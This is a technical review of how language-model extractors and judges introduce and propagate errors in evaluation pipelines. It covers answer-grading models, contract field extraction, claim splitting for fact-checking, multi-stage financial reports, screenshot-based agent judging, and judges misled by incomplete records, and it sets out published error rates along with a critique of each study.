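Developers have tried to replace fixed patterns with trained models in two ways. xFinder (2024) is a small model trained to find the answer in a response so that a program can compare it with the answer key. xVerify (2025) decides directly whether a response agrees with the key, which removes the separate extraction step.

BERT-as-a-Judge, the grader that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built, also skips extraction. It reads the question, the full response and the answer key, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. They trained it on about a million labelled examples. It has 210 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. The table shows how often each method disagreed with the correct labels.

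| Task | Pattern matching | Patterns, with the trained grader when parsing fails | Trained grader for every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 11.2% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| Questions about a passage | 27.0% | 24.8% | 10.8% |
| Maths | 12.7% | 10.1% | 6.1% |

The method in the middle column is a common compromise because it calls the trained grader, which takes more compute, only when the parser finds nothing. It helps surprisingly little, since most errors occur after the parser has found something, and the program never calls the grader for them. Sally's dolls would be one of these cases, because the parser returned a number.

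The trained grader's advantage may be slightly overstated. The same model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled both the training and the test examples, so the grader could have learned to repeat Nemotron's mistakes. Human evaluators disagreed with about 2.5% of Nemotron's labels, so the grader's 2.3% error rate is too close to the noise in the labels to be exact. The gap between 2.3% and 11.2% is too large for labelling errors to explain. Larger models did about as well without special training, and having them reason before giving a verdict didn't improve accuracy.

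A general-purpose model can also do the extraction. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) combined patterns with GPT-4o-mini for most of their multiple-choice tests. They told GPT-4o-mini to return the letter of the chosen option, or "NONE" if the response hadn't clearly chosen one, which gave it an alternative to guessing. Across all their tests, 99.9% of 102,048 responses received a valid score.

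One of the researchers then checked 1,280 items and disagreed with the pipeline on 17, or 1.3%. Ten of these were among the 253 items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and none were among the 88 maths problems. Except for a random sample of 100 free-form answers, the researcher checked only responses that the pipeline had marked wrong or couldn't read, so the check could find correct answers that got no credit but very few wrong answers that were marked correct. Checking a sample of the responses marked correct would fill that gap.

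### Filling in fields from documents

To fill in a form, an extractor has to find each value in a long document, put it in the right field and recognise when the document doesn't give one. Han and Jalagam (2025) tested this on contracts in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*. They work for Box, which sells document-management software. They used models from 2024, so current systems may well do better.

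One study measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Its best practical set-up scored 0.82 at extracting basic details, such as the parties, dates and governing law, from CUAD, a public collection of contracts labelled by legal experts. A second attempt at missed fields raised the score to 0.84. On the study's own collection of leases, which had more than 40 fields each, scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.48, depending on the model and settings.

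Some of the errors on CUAD arose before the text reached the extractor. To save money, Han and Jalagam's system splits each contract into chunks and sends only the most relevant ones to the model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a basic selection method gave an F1 of 0.66 and a trained one gave 0.76. When they used the correct values to choose the chunks, the same model scored 0.94. A working system wouldn't have those values, but the result suggests that the model could usually extract a value once it had the right passage. Choosing better chunks can help more than sending more text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 with 8,192 better-chosen tokens and 0.77 with 64,000 tokens chosen by the basic method.

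#### Missing, wrong and invented values

Han and Jalagam calculate F1 for each field in each document and average the results. If a field should contain one value, a blank and a wrong value both score zero, so the scores don't show which kind of error the extractor made. The two errors have very different effects on whoever uses the form next.

Whether an extractor omits a value, gets it wrong or invents it matters in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Suppose a trial report describes two liver injuries but doesn't mention the patients' ages, and an extractor fills in a form that asks for the number of liver injuries and the average age. If it leaves the injury field blank, a reviewer can see that something is missing and look it up. If it enters 0, a program adding up injuries across trials will include the zero, making the drug look safer. If it enters 54 for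 the average age, it has invented the number, and only someone who returns to the source would notice.

Reporting the three errors separately would help a team choose an extractor. One that leaves 10% of fields blank creates extra work, but one that fills 10% with plausible wrong numbers may change the review's conclusions.

#### A second model that checks the values

Han and Jalagam also had a grading model review the extractor's work. It received the same document and instructions, plus the extracted values, and could correct any it judged wrong. On CUAD, the grader's values matched the answer key 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the extractor's. On hard cases the gap was wider, 76.6% to 61.1%. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed value is easier than finding one.

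The grader still missed many errors. Its values matched the extractor's in 86.3% of cases, but the extractor was right in only 73.3%. If both comparisons used the same definition of a match, the two models gave the same wrong value in at least 13% of cases, which is about half of the 26.7% that the extractor got wrong. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that a value is right.

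This also affects how Box monitors its live system. Privacy rules prevent the company from keeping customers' documents, so the grader scores the extractor's output as it is produced. A dashboard shows an average quality score of 100% for fields that name a language and 49.5% for ordinal numbers. The low score is a useful warning, but the perfect score means only that the grader found no problems, and the grader could miss some of the extractor's errors.

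### Valid form, wrong content

A format check tests whether the output has the required fields and whether each contains the right type of value, but it doesn't compare the values with the source, so wrong values can pass. In one of Han and Jalagam's examples, a contract gave no end date, so the model added 50 days to 2 February 2024 and entered 24 March. They present this as a case where step-by-step reasoning led to the correct value, but 2024 was a leap year, so the date should have been 23 March. A format check would accept either date because both are valid.

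Forcing models to follow a format had mixed effects on accuracy. On the leases, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 from 0.39 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.40 to 0.42, but left Gemini 1.5 Flash's at 0.36. Even 0.48 is low for a form that people might rely on without checking.

A strict format can also encourage the model to invent values. Han and Jalagam's sample form requires an effective date and has no option for "not stated". If a contract has no such date and the system enforces the form, the model has to enter something. Allowing "not stated" in every field avoids this, and also distinguishes values missing from the document from values the extractor failed to find.

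#### When worse evidence gives better formatting

Outputs may even pass format checks more often as the evidence gets worse, as in Rahman's experiment with consumer complaints. For each of 60 cases, he prepared a clean version of the evidence, one with details lost through compression, one with parts missing and one with conflicting information. GLM-5.2 processed each version in three stages, first making a decision, then auditing the evidence and the decision, and finally handling any problem that needed escalating. Of 720 planned calls, 713 produced usable records. The table shows how often the output had a valid format.

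| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% |

The clean evidence produced the most invalid output, so someone monitoring only format errors would have concluded that it was causing the trouble. Rahman doesn't establish why this happened, but he mentions one possible reason, which is that the model has less to fit into the form when evidence is missing. The increases for evidence with missing parts were small enough that they could be due to chance.

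The success rate was between 42% and 52% with clean evidence and zero at every stage with damaged evidence. The drop is less bad than it sounds, because Rahman counted an output as a success only if it had a valid format and the model itself gave a positive judgment of validity. Every well-formed output from clean evidence met this standard, and none from damaged evidence did. The model may often have been right to give a negative judgment. At the audit stage, all 141 well-formed outputs from damaged evidence reported a problem, although six also gave false assurance by the model's own coding.

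The experiment is therefore better evidence about format checks than about whether damaged evidence misleads a model. No person independently checked the decisions, and Rahman ran the experiment once with one model. The rate of valid output from clean evidence was also low, which left it unusually far to rise. In a system that enforces the format, nearly every output would be valid whatever the evidence, so the rate couldn't rise much, but nobody could use it to detect damaged evidence either.

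Detecting a problem also didn't lead to a successful result in any of the 112 cases where damaged evidence produced a well-formed escalation output. Rahman didn't test whether retrieving the missing information or asking a person would have helped.

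## How extraction errors change verdicts

The error rates in the previous sections can't be read as rates of wrong verdicts, because a distorted claim may still be true and an omitted one may be irrelevant to the judge's question. The effect on verdicts depends on which claims the errors affect, how the judge handles the other claims, and how a program combines the results. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of this effect.

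### From error rates to wrong verdicts

A pipeline catches a false claim only if the extractor includes it, doesn't silently correct it, and the judge then rejects it. Let o be the omission rate, c the silent correction rate and s the judge's sensitivity, meaning the share of false claims that it rejects. Then:

P(catch) = (1 − o)(1 − c)s

Suppose the omission rate is 12%, which is close to Claimify's, and the judge's sensitivity is 90%. The silent correction rate for ordinary claim extractors is unknown, so 3% is a guess. The pipeline then catches 0.88 × 0.97 × 0.90 of false claims, or about 77%. Of 1,000 false claims, the extractor omits 120 and corrects about 26, and the judge wrongly accepts about 85. Nearly two thirds of the misses therefore occur during extraction. A team that tested only its judge would expect to catch 90% of false claims, but even a perfect judge would raise the pipeline's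 rate only to 85%.

Distortions can also make a pipeline reject an accurate text. If the extractor distorts 1% of claims and a text yields 30, the chance of at least one distorted claim is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. With 100 claims, it is 63%. If one false claim fails the whole text, these figures are upper limits on the share of accurate texts that fail because of distortion, since some distorted claims are still true and the judge misses some of the false ones.

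With a percentage score, the effect depends on which claims the extractor drops. A text with 15 true claims and 5 false ones should score 75%. If the extractor drops three of the false claims, the score rises to 15/17, or 88%. If it drops three true ones instead, the score falls to 71%. An extractor that drops the same fraction of true and false claims leaves the score at 75% on average, even though it misses some false claims. A pipeline can therefore produce accurate average scores and still be poor at finding individual errors.

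### When the errors aren't independent

The formula for the probability of catching a false claim is exact if each rate is measured on the false claims that reach that stage. But most published rates are averages over all claims, and most claims are true. Using those averages assumes independence, meaning that extraction is no more likely to miss false claims than true ones, and that the false claims that reach the judge are no harder to judge than usual.

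Both assumptions can fail. Some extractors drop vague or ambiguous sentences, which may be false more often than precise ones. If the omission rate is 12% overall but 30% for false claims, the pipeline catches 61% of false claims instead of 77%. Silent corrections probably remove mostly errors that the extractor can easily detect, such as the wrong year for a famous treaty. The judge would easily detect those errors too, so the remaining errors are harder than average and the judge's sensitivity to them is lower. This overlap is more likely when the same model extracts and judges.

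The 26% figure also assumes independence, so it is probably too high if distortions cluster as the unsupported claims in AI Overviews did.

### Errors that pass through several stages

Some pipelines repeat the extraction step, with each model working only from the previous one's output. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces wrong numbers through four model calls that produce a financial report. The first call extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a narrative, and the fourth reviews it for consistency. After the first call, a program altered 346 numbers across 140 tasks.

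In one example, the first call extracts Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second call calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the third writes about rising costs and supply chain problems. The fourth approves the report because it is consistent and the call has no filings to check it against.

Two detectors looked for the incorrect numbers after each stage. One was GPT-4o, which had to rely on what seemed suspicious, and the other was a program that compared the numbers with reference values.

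| Stage | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as they move from raw figures into prose. This is plausible, but the detection rates are shares of all 346 numbers, including any that a later stage left out. In a second experiment, with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the wrong numbers were still in the final report. If the first pipeline also dropped some, part of the decline in detection comes from numbers that were no longer there to detect. Dropping a wrong number doesn't always improve the report, because a false conclusion drawn from it can remain.

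The second experiment also tested when to check the numbers. When a program checked them after every stage and passed corrections on, 16.2% of the wrong numbers survived, compared with 58.4% when there was only one check at the end. Singh and Pawar take this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than having one at all. But the final check could only report errors, not correct them, so it could do almost nothing to reduce that figure. A final check that could send the report back for revision might have done much better.

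#### Why repeated checks add little

Singh and Pawar predict the share of wrong numbers that all three checks miss by multiplying the shares that each check misses. Those shares were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, which gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. The measured share was 16.2%, and they attribute the gap to reformatting and rounding, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

Their other results suggest a larger problem with the formula. The first check caught 75.4% of the wrong numbers, and all three together caught 76.9%. The second and third checks caught only about 6% of what the first had missed, whereas under the formula the second alone would catch 52%. A number whose format gets it past one check will usually get past the next check of the same kind. All three checks missed 23% of the wrong numbers, more than double the prediction. The share that survived to the final report was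 lower only because some of the missed numbers didn't reach it.

It therefore makes sense to check right after the first extraction and to use a different method for any second check. Corrections can also cause omissions. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the next model removed the wrong number but didn't insert the right one.

#### Tracing a wrong result to its cause

Measuring the accuracy of each stage helps locate errors but doesn't show how many wrong results each stage causes. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the peer reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers into a reference set for evaluating AI reviewers. The pipeline splits reviews into single opinions, sorts them into 23 topics and groups those that make the same point. When another reviewer or the paper's authors dispute an opinion, a model decides who was right by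 reading the meta-review, which accompanies the final decision and summarizes the reviews and discussion.

PhD students checked the output for 50 papers. Topic labels were entirely correct in 85% of reviews, and 93% of the grouping was correct. The pipeline was right about 81% of errors found through disputes between reviewers, but only 67% of those found through disputes between reviewers and authors. For rejected papers, the rate for reviewer-author disputes was 50%. The pipeline was weakest at this judgement near the end, where it often had little evidence because many meta-reviews don't discuss the disputed point.

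Multiplying the four rates gives 43%, but this isn't the share of references that are correct. The pipeline discarded only about 6% of the grouped opinions, and many of the rest never involved a dispute. A wrong topic label also may not affect the decision about who was right. To learn how much final error comes from bad splitting, a team has to replace the splitter's output with a correct version and rerun the later stages.

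Deng and colleagues measured what happens when reference material is incomplete. On average, a paper's human reviewers together covered only 9 of the 23 topics. The researchers split the comments in AI-written reviews by whether the humans had covered the topic, and had a model score both groups against the human reviews. On a scale from 1 to 5, comments on uncovered topics scored 0.27 points lower for correctness, 0.35 lower for thoroughness and 0.15 lower for clarity. Clarity shouldn't depend on the reference, so some of those comments may simply have been worse. The rest of the gap in correctness and thoroughness is probably a penalty for raising points that the human reviewers hadn't mentioned.

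### The case for extraction

Since extraction adds errors, it needs to make judging easier by enough to compensate. The argument for it has three premises:

- A judge is more accurate on small units than on the whole text.
- The gain in accuracy is larger than the loss from extraction errors.
- The errors don't fall mainly on the content that decides the verdict.

Hu and colleagues express the first two as a comparison. Let A(k) be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Without splitting, the pipeline's accuracy is A(kₒ)(1 − eᵣ), where kₒ is the complexity of the whole text and eᵣ is the error from a single search for evidence. With splitting, it is A(k_d)(1 − E), a shortened form of their earlier formula, where k_d is the lower complexity of each claim and E covers splitting and retrieval errors. Splitting helps if the second accuracy is higher.

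If the single search makes no errors, splitting and judging the whole text are equally accurate when the added error E = 1 − A(kₒ)/A(k_d). For a judge that is 80% accurate on whole texts and 90% accurate on single claims, splitting improves accuracy as long as the added error is below 11%. If the judge is instead 88% accurate on whole texts and still 90% accurate on single claims, the limit is only about 2%, so the same extractor can improve the first judge's accuracy and reduce the second's.

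The formula overstates the effect of noise because it counts every added error as a wrong verdict. But two errors can cancel out, and even a judge that guesses is right about half the time when there are two possible verdicts.

The formula leaves out the third premise. An extractor with a 2% error rate is harmless if the errors affect background details, but useless if they affect the one false claim in each text.

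### Splitting short and long texts

Hu and colleagues tested splitting on 382 claims from WICE, a collection drawn from Wikipedia in which most claims are one sentence long. They split the claims with three prompts: FActScore's, VeriScore's and one developed with WICE. Two small models, AlignScore and MiniCheck, judged whether Wikipedia articles supported each claim. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing.

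| Splitting method | Claims per text | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| WICE prompt | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

Splitting claims made MiniCheck less accurate with every prompt, by 3 to 9 percentage points. AlignScore, the weaker judge, became more accurate with two of the three prompts. These gains are weak evidence that splitting helps weak judges more, because AlignScore was barely better than guessing and gains of about two points on 382 claims could be chance. MiniCheck's nine-point loss with FActScore's prompt is much stronger evidence that splitting can reduce accuracy.

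The splitting prompts may not have caused the whole loss. Each claim triggered its own search, so splitting also created more chances to retrieve the wrong article. The scores are combined with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score, so one such error can make the whole text fail. If two claims score 0.95 and a third scores 0.1 because it uses "he" without a name, the text scores 0.25 and fails. A text with one score of 0.1 needs nine claims at 0.95 to pass.

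#### Longer texts

If splitting helps by reducing complexity, it should help more with longer texts. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding the preceding sentences from Wikipedia to each WICE claim. Splitting no longer reduced MiniCheck's accuracy, but all the scores, with or without splitting, were between 55% and 57%. They also kept the original labels, which described only the final claim. If an added sentence lacked support, the label for the longer text could be wrong, so this experiment provides little evidence about splitting.

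A better test used answers from Bing Chat. The researchers combined one to nine single-sentence claims into each text and counted the text as unsupported if any claim was false. They told GPT-4o to split each text into a specified number of claims. The table shows F1 scores for some of the combinations.

| Sentences in the text | Not split | 3 claims | 6 claims | 9 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
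| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence into claims only lowered the F1 score. Texts of five sentences scored highest when split into three or four claims, and texts of nine sentences when split into six. The scores can be compared across each row but not down the columns, because longer texts are more likely to contain a false claim and F1 depends on how common each label is.

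These results support the premise that smaller units are easier to judge, but only up to a point. They also suggest that many extractors split too finely. The best number of claims was usually below the number of sentences, whereas FActScore's prompt split the single sentences in WICE into nearly four claims on average.

#### Repairing the split

Hu and colleagues studied how splitting causes wrong verdicts by reading cases that the judge got right when given the whole text but wrong after splitting. They based their four error types on these cases, then used GPT-4o to find the same errors in a larger set of claims. FActScore's prompt caused far more over-decomposition than VeriScore's, which omitted more context.

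In another experiment, a model revised the claims after being shown the errors detected in them, and GPT-4o-mini served as the judge. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 65.3% when the answers were not split into claims and 57.9% when they were split with FActScore's prompt. Revising the FActScore claims raised accuracy to 67.0%. Revising VeriScore's claims raised it only from 67.3% to 68.3%. On a set of political claims, revision raised accuracy by about half a point for both methods.

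The large gain for FActScore suggests that bad splitting, as well as bad retrieval, caused much of its loss. Part of the gain may come from using GPT-4o to find the errors, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the original splitting. The researchers didn't report a revised version for WICE, so it's unclear whether revision would have restored MiniCheck's accuracy there.

### Matching evidence to each claim

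Splitting a claim well may still not help if the judge receives the wrong evidence for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. A model split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

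Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims with different kinds of help. The researchers excluded claims that remained unverified. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| What the judge received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, only the matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
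| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, only the matching evidence for each | 0.549 |

Splitting clearly helped only when the judge had both matching evidence and correct labels. With all the evidence repeated, the gain was small and may have been due to chance. With matching evidence but no labels, the judge performed slightly worse than without splitting, perhaps because the selected sentences lacked context from the full articles.

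Even the best result is modest, given that the judge received the correct answer for every sub-claim. Either the model combined the answers poorly or the labels for the sub-claims often didn't determine the label for the whole claim, and better extraction can't fix either problem.

A working system has to predict the labels. When Qwen3-14B predicted them, the score was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These results varied more between runs and may come from a smaller test set, so the 0.596 doesn't establish that splitting still helps. The 0.434 is a large drop, and suggests that wrong answers about the parts can do more harm than no answers.

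The researchers also predicted labels with a graph neural network, a model that represents tweets and articles as connected points. It labeled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. Akhter and colleagues argue that such caution limits the damage from wrong labels. Their results don't show this clearly, because with matching evidence the network's labels led to a score of 0.584, no better than Qwen's, and varied much more. The network also identified only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen, so this kind of caution is of little use in a check meant to find false claims.

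Two other collections had no matched sentences, so each sub-claim came with all the evidence and no label. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on the collection that covered many subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on the one about COVID-19. The second difference was within the margin of error.

In this study, people matched the evidence to claims. If a model does the matching instead, it adds another extraction step, which can omit the one sentence that refutes a claim.

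### Judging agents from screenshots

The clearest evidence for extraction comes from long records that are hard to read in full. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate websites. Its judge decides whether an agent completed its task, whether it saw the information needed to justify its answer, and whether that information supports the answer's main claims.

The judge first lists the text and visual details in each screenshot, with instructions not to assess the agent's success yet. It then matches items on the list to the claims in the agent's answer and to requirements that people wrote for the task. Finally, it decides whether the matched items support the claims and meet the requirements.

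In one task, a user with no technical background wanted a data analytics course for beginners on Coursera. The agent never left the homepage, but recommended a Google certificate and called it suitable for beginners. The list contained the certificate's name and provider but not its level, so the judge could tell that the recommendation, however sensible, didn't come from anything the agent had seen.

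The researchers compared this method with three ways of giving the screenshots directly to the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The table shows how often the model's verdicts agreed with human verdicts, grouped by how many steps the agent took.

| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
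| Groups of eight screenshots, with text read from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight screenshots only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

This is a large advantage, but the alternatives all limited what the judge could see. Reducing the resolution removes small details, and dividing the screenshots into groups prevents the judge from seeing the whole record at once. The experiment therefore shows that extraction is better than these compromises, but not that it is better than reading the complete record. Length doesn't explain the whole advantage, since the gap was at least 17 points even for the shortest records. Listing the evidence before judging may also help by making the judge more careful.

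#### What the extraction step missed

The extraction step was less reliable for visual details. The judge agreed with people on 95% of tasks that involved matching a user's words to a website's labels, but on 86% of tasks that depended on images, icons or layout. In one visual task, an agent recommended a table and described its round top and slim legs. The product photo showed both, but the extracted list left them out. Three judge models all failed to recognise that the evidence fully supported the answer.

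This omission caused a false alarm because the extractor left out part of the evidence, making a correct statement appear to lack support. When an extractor instead omits a claim from the text being checked, any error in that claim goes undetected.

Nam and colleagues' pipeline can omit relevant items at a second point, the matching step. The final step receives only the items that the matching step selected, so it can reject a bad match but can't recover a relevant item that the matching step missed. In the Coursera example, the matching step made the opposite mistake when it accepted the course title as evidence of what the course covered, although the requirement called for a description or curriculum.

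#### Step by step or all at once

Judging can get worse when a record is split into small pieces that are never recombined. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 133 phone tasks, each with about eight criteria. One version of their judge read the full record of screenshots and actions. Another assessed each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot appeared to satisfy it.

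On 128 records, agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.77 for the judge that read the full record and between 0.51 and 0.61 for the one that worked step by step. The step-by-step judge wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the full-record judge.

The rule for combining the results probably explains much of the difference. If a judge wrongly considers a criterion met in 0.5% of screenshots, the chance that this happens at least once in 40 screenshots is 18%. A single screenshot can also be misleading, since it may show the right item in a shopping basket but not that the agent later removed it.

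Nam and colleagues' method also processes screenshots one at a time, but it only records what they contain, and the judge reaches its verdict from the combined list. The two results are therefore compatible. In *iOSWorld*, a judge with no extraction step also agreed with people on 89% of pass-or-fail decisions about records of up to 50 steps. A long record alone isn't enough reason to extract if the judge only has to decide whether the agent finished the task. Extraction is more useful when the judge has to find support for every detail of an answer.

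### When extraction is likely to help

Extraction is most likely to improve verdicts when the judge can't read the source properly in one pass, or when a text makes several separate claims. Results on WICE suggest leaving a single sentence whole if the judge is capable. For texts of several sentences, extracting a few substantial claims seems to work better than extracting many small ones.

The extractor must also preserve whatever the verdict depends on. A written list works better for questions about prices than for questions about the shape of a table. When the verdict depends on a condition, a qualifier, or a wrong number that the extractor might correct, the judge may also need the source.

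If the rule for combining verdicts fails a text for a single false claim, the extractor must be very accurate. To keep the chance of any distortion in a text of 30 claims below 5%, it can distort at most about 0.17% of claims. In the comparison on Copilot answers, even the best extractor exceeded that limit, with about 1% of its claims not entailed by the source.

As judges improve, extraction has less room to help. By Hu and colleagues' formula, if a judge is 95% accurate on whole texts and 97% accurate on single claims, extraction improves accuracy only if it adds less than about 2% error. Extractors are improving too, so extraction could become either more or less useful. Hu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and their results may not hold for current ones.

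Extraction can raise a judge's overall accuracy while making it miss more of the cases a particular check is meant to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trial reports describe a serious safety problem, and a judge reading the full reports finds all 20 but raises many false alarms. If extraction removes 30 false alarms and hides 5 of the real problems, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, but the judge now misses a quarter of the reports that describe a serious safety problem.

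## Judges that see both the extract and the source

The obvious remedy for extraction errors is to give the judge the source as well as the extract. If an extract of the trial text omits the liver injuries, a judge asked about safety can still find them in the source.

This remedy assumes that the judge will check the extract against the source, but a judge may instead rely on the extract. Han and Jalagam's grading model, which had both the contract and the extracted values, gave the same wrong value for about half of the extractor's errors. To test a judge, a developer can run it twice on texts with a known extraction error, first with the source alone and then with both the source and the extract. The judge should do about equally well both times unless it relies on the extract, in which case it will do worse the second time.

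In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave judges two documents and a line from a record of which documents newer ones had replaced. The record stands in for an extract because it briefly states what the judge could otherwise infer from the documents. It is an imperfect stand-in because the researchers created its gaps by deleting entries at random, whereas an extractor's omissions may follow a pattern.

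### A record with half its entries missing

The documents were RFCs, a series that includes the internet's technical standards. Its publisher keeps an index of which RFCs have replaced others. For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues wrote questions asking which document specified something on a given date, and answers that each cited one RFC. The judge had to decide whether the answer was valid. It was given the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer RFC, but the researchers had removed any sentence that stated the replacement or named the other document, so the judge usually had to infer the replacement.

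| Item | What the answer cites | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An RFC that a newer one had already replaced | No |
| Control | The newer RFC | Yes |
| Date control | The older RFC, on a date before its replacement existed | Yes |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes |

The date controls and decoys expose judges that rely on shortcuts. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was rejecting old documents whatever the date. The decoys expose a judge that rejects any case with a newer document on the same subject.

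A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited RFC and gave its replacement as the reason. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation in the pilot, it objected to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for 11, so only those 11 counted.

With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a simple lookup in the record would. They also rejected fewer decoys. Following the record therefore works well when the record is complete.

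The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught. The judge had both documents in every column.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
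| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the "in force" line, every judge missed faults it had caught from the documents alone, and none caught a fault it had previously missed. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without objection. One of the newer RFCs is titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", and Gemini caught the RFC 1142 fault without the record but missed it with the record.

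The result held when Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a second random half of the record removed. Each judge lost between 7 and 18 catches and gained none. The two sets shared 12 faults, so the finding is based on 36 different replacements. Differences between judges are less certain. In the pilot, Claude lost only one of 11 catches on a smaller and mostly different set.

It may have been reasonable for the judges to trust the line, because the prompt presented it as the result of an "amendment record lookup" and didn't indicate that anything was missing. A prompt that supplies an extract without comment gives a judge the same reason to trust it.

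A judge may also notice the conflict but have no way to report it. The researchers tested this by adding "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, but no other judge chose it for more than three. The option is easy to add and would have alerted a developer using Gemini, but it wouldn't have helped much with the other judges.

### Labels and warnings

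Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made the line true but recovered few of the lost catches. An extract can therefore mislead a judge by omission even if everything in it is accurate.

Three of the four judges did much better when the line was labelled as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or when they were warned that the record omitted some replacements. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude caught 17 faults, as many as without the record, though not exactly the same ones. It had lost so few that its recovery wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most five of the 13 faults it had lost.

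False alarms returned along with the catches. The table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly rejected.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was right about every decoy, and the documents contained no new reason to doubt it, so a general warning wouldn't have made a judge that weighed the two sources against each other reject more decoys. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents. If so, a warning is worth adding when the extract is often incomplete and the judge can work well from the source alone, but much of the benefit of a good extract is lost.

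The RFC documents made that switch unusually easy, because a replacement often has nearly the same title and abstract as the original. Without the record, GPT-5.5 caught all 33 faults where the two titles were nearly identical and 13 of the 15 where they differed. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 and 2 of the 15. Contracts and their amendments may look much less alike.

The same researchers also tried a record that an AI pipeline had extracted from Indian regulations on rooftop solar power. People checked a sample of 34 entries and found five that recorded a change where there was none. However, the AI-built answer key was also unreliable. It differed from the human reviewers' outcomes in 18 of 60 cases, so the study can't show how judges respond to a real extractor's errors.

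#### Warnings about earlier scores

Warnings have had mixed results in other settings. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a revision number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4. Seven models gave lower scores when they saw the note, an effect called anchoring. The average drop was 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

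Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the note didn't help on the one text where the researchers tried it. The drop was 0.43 without the instruction and 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

The instruction worked better when the note contained a category. On 219 messages from a compliance system, a wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the instruction, accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the label. But on 222 other messages that an older classifier had mislabeled, even with the instruction, seeing the old label reduced the share GPT-4.1 corrected from 30% to 23%.

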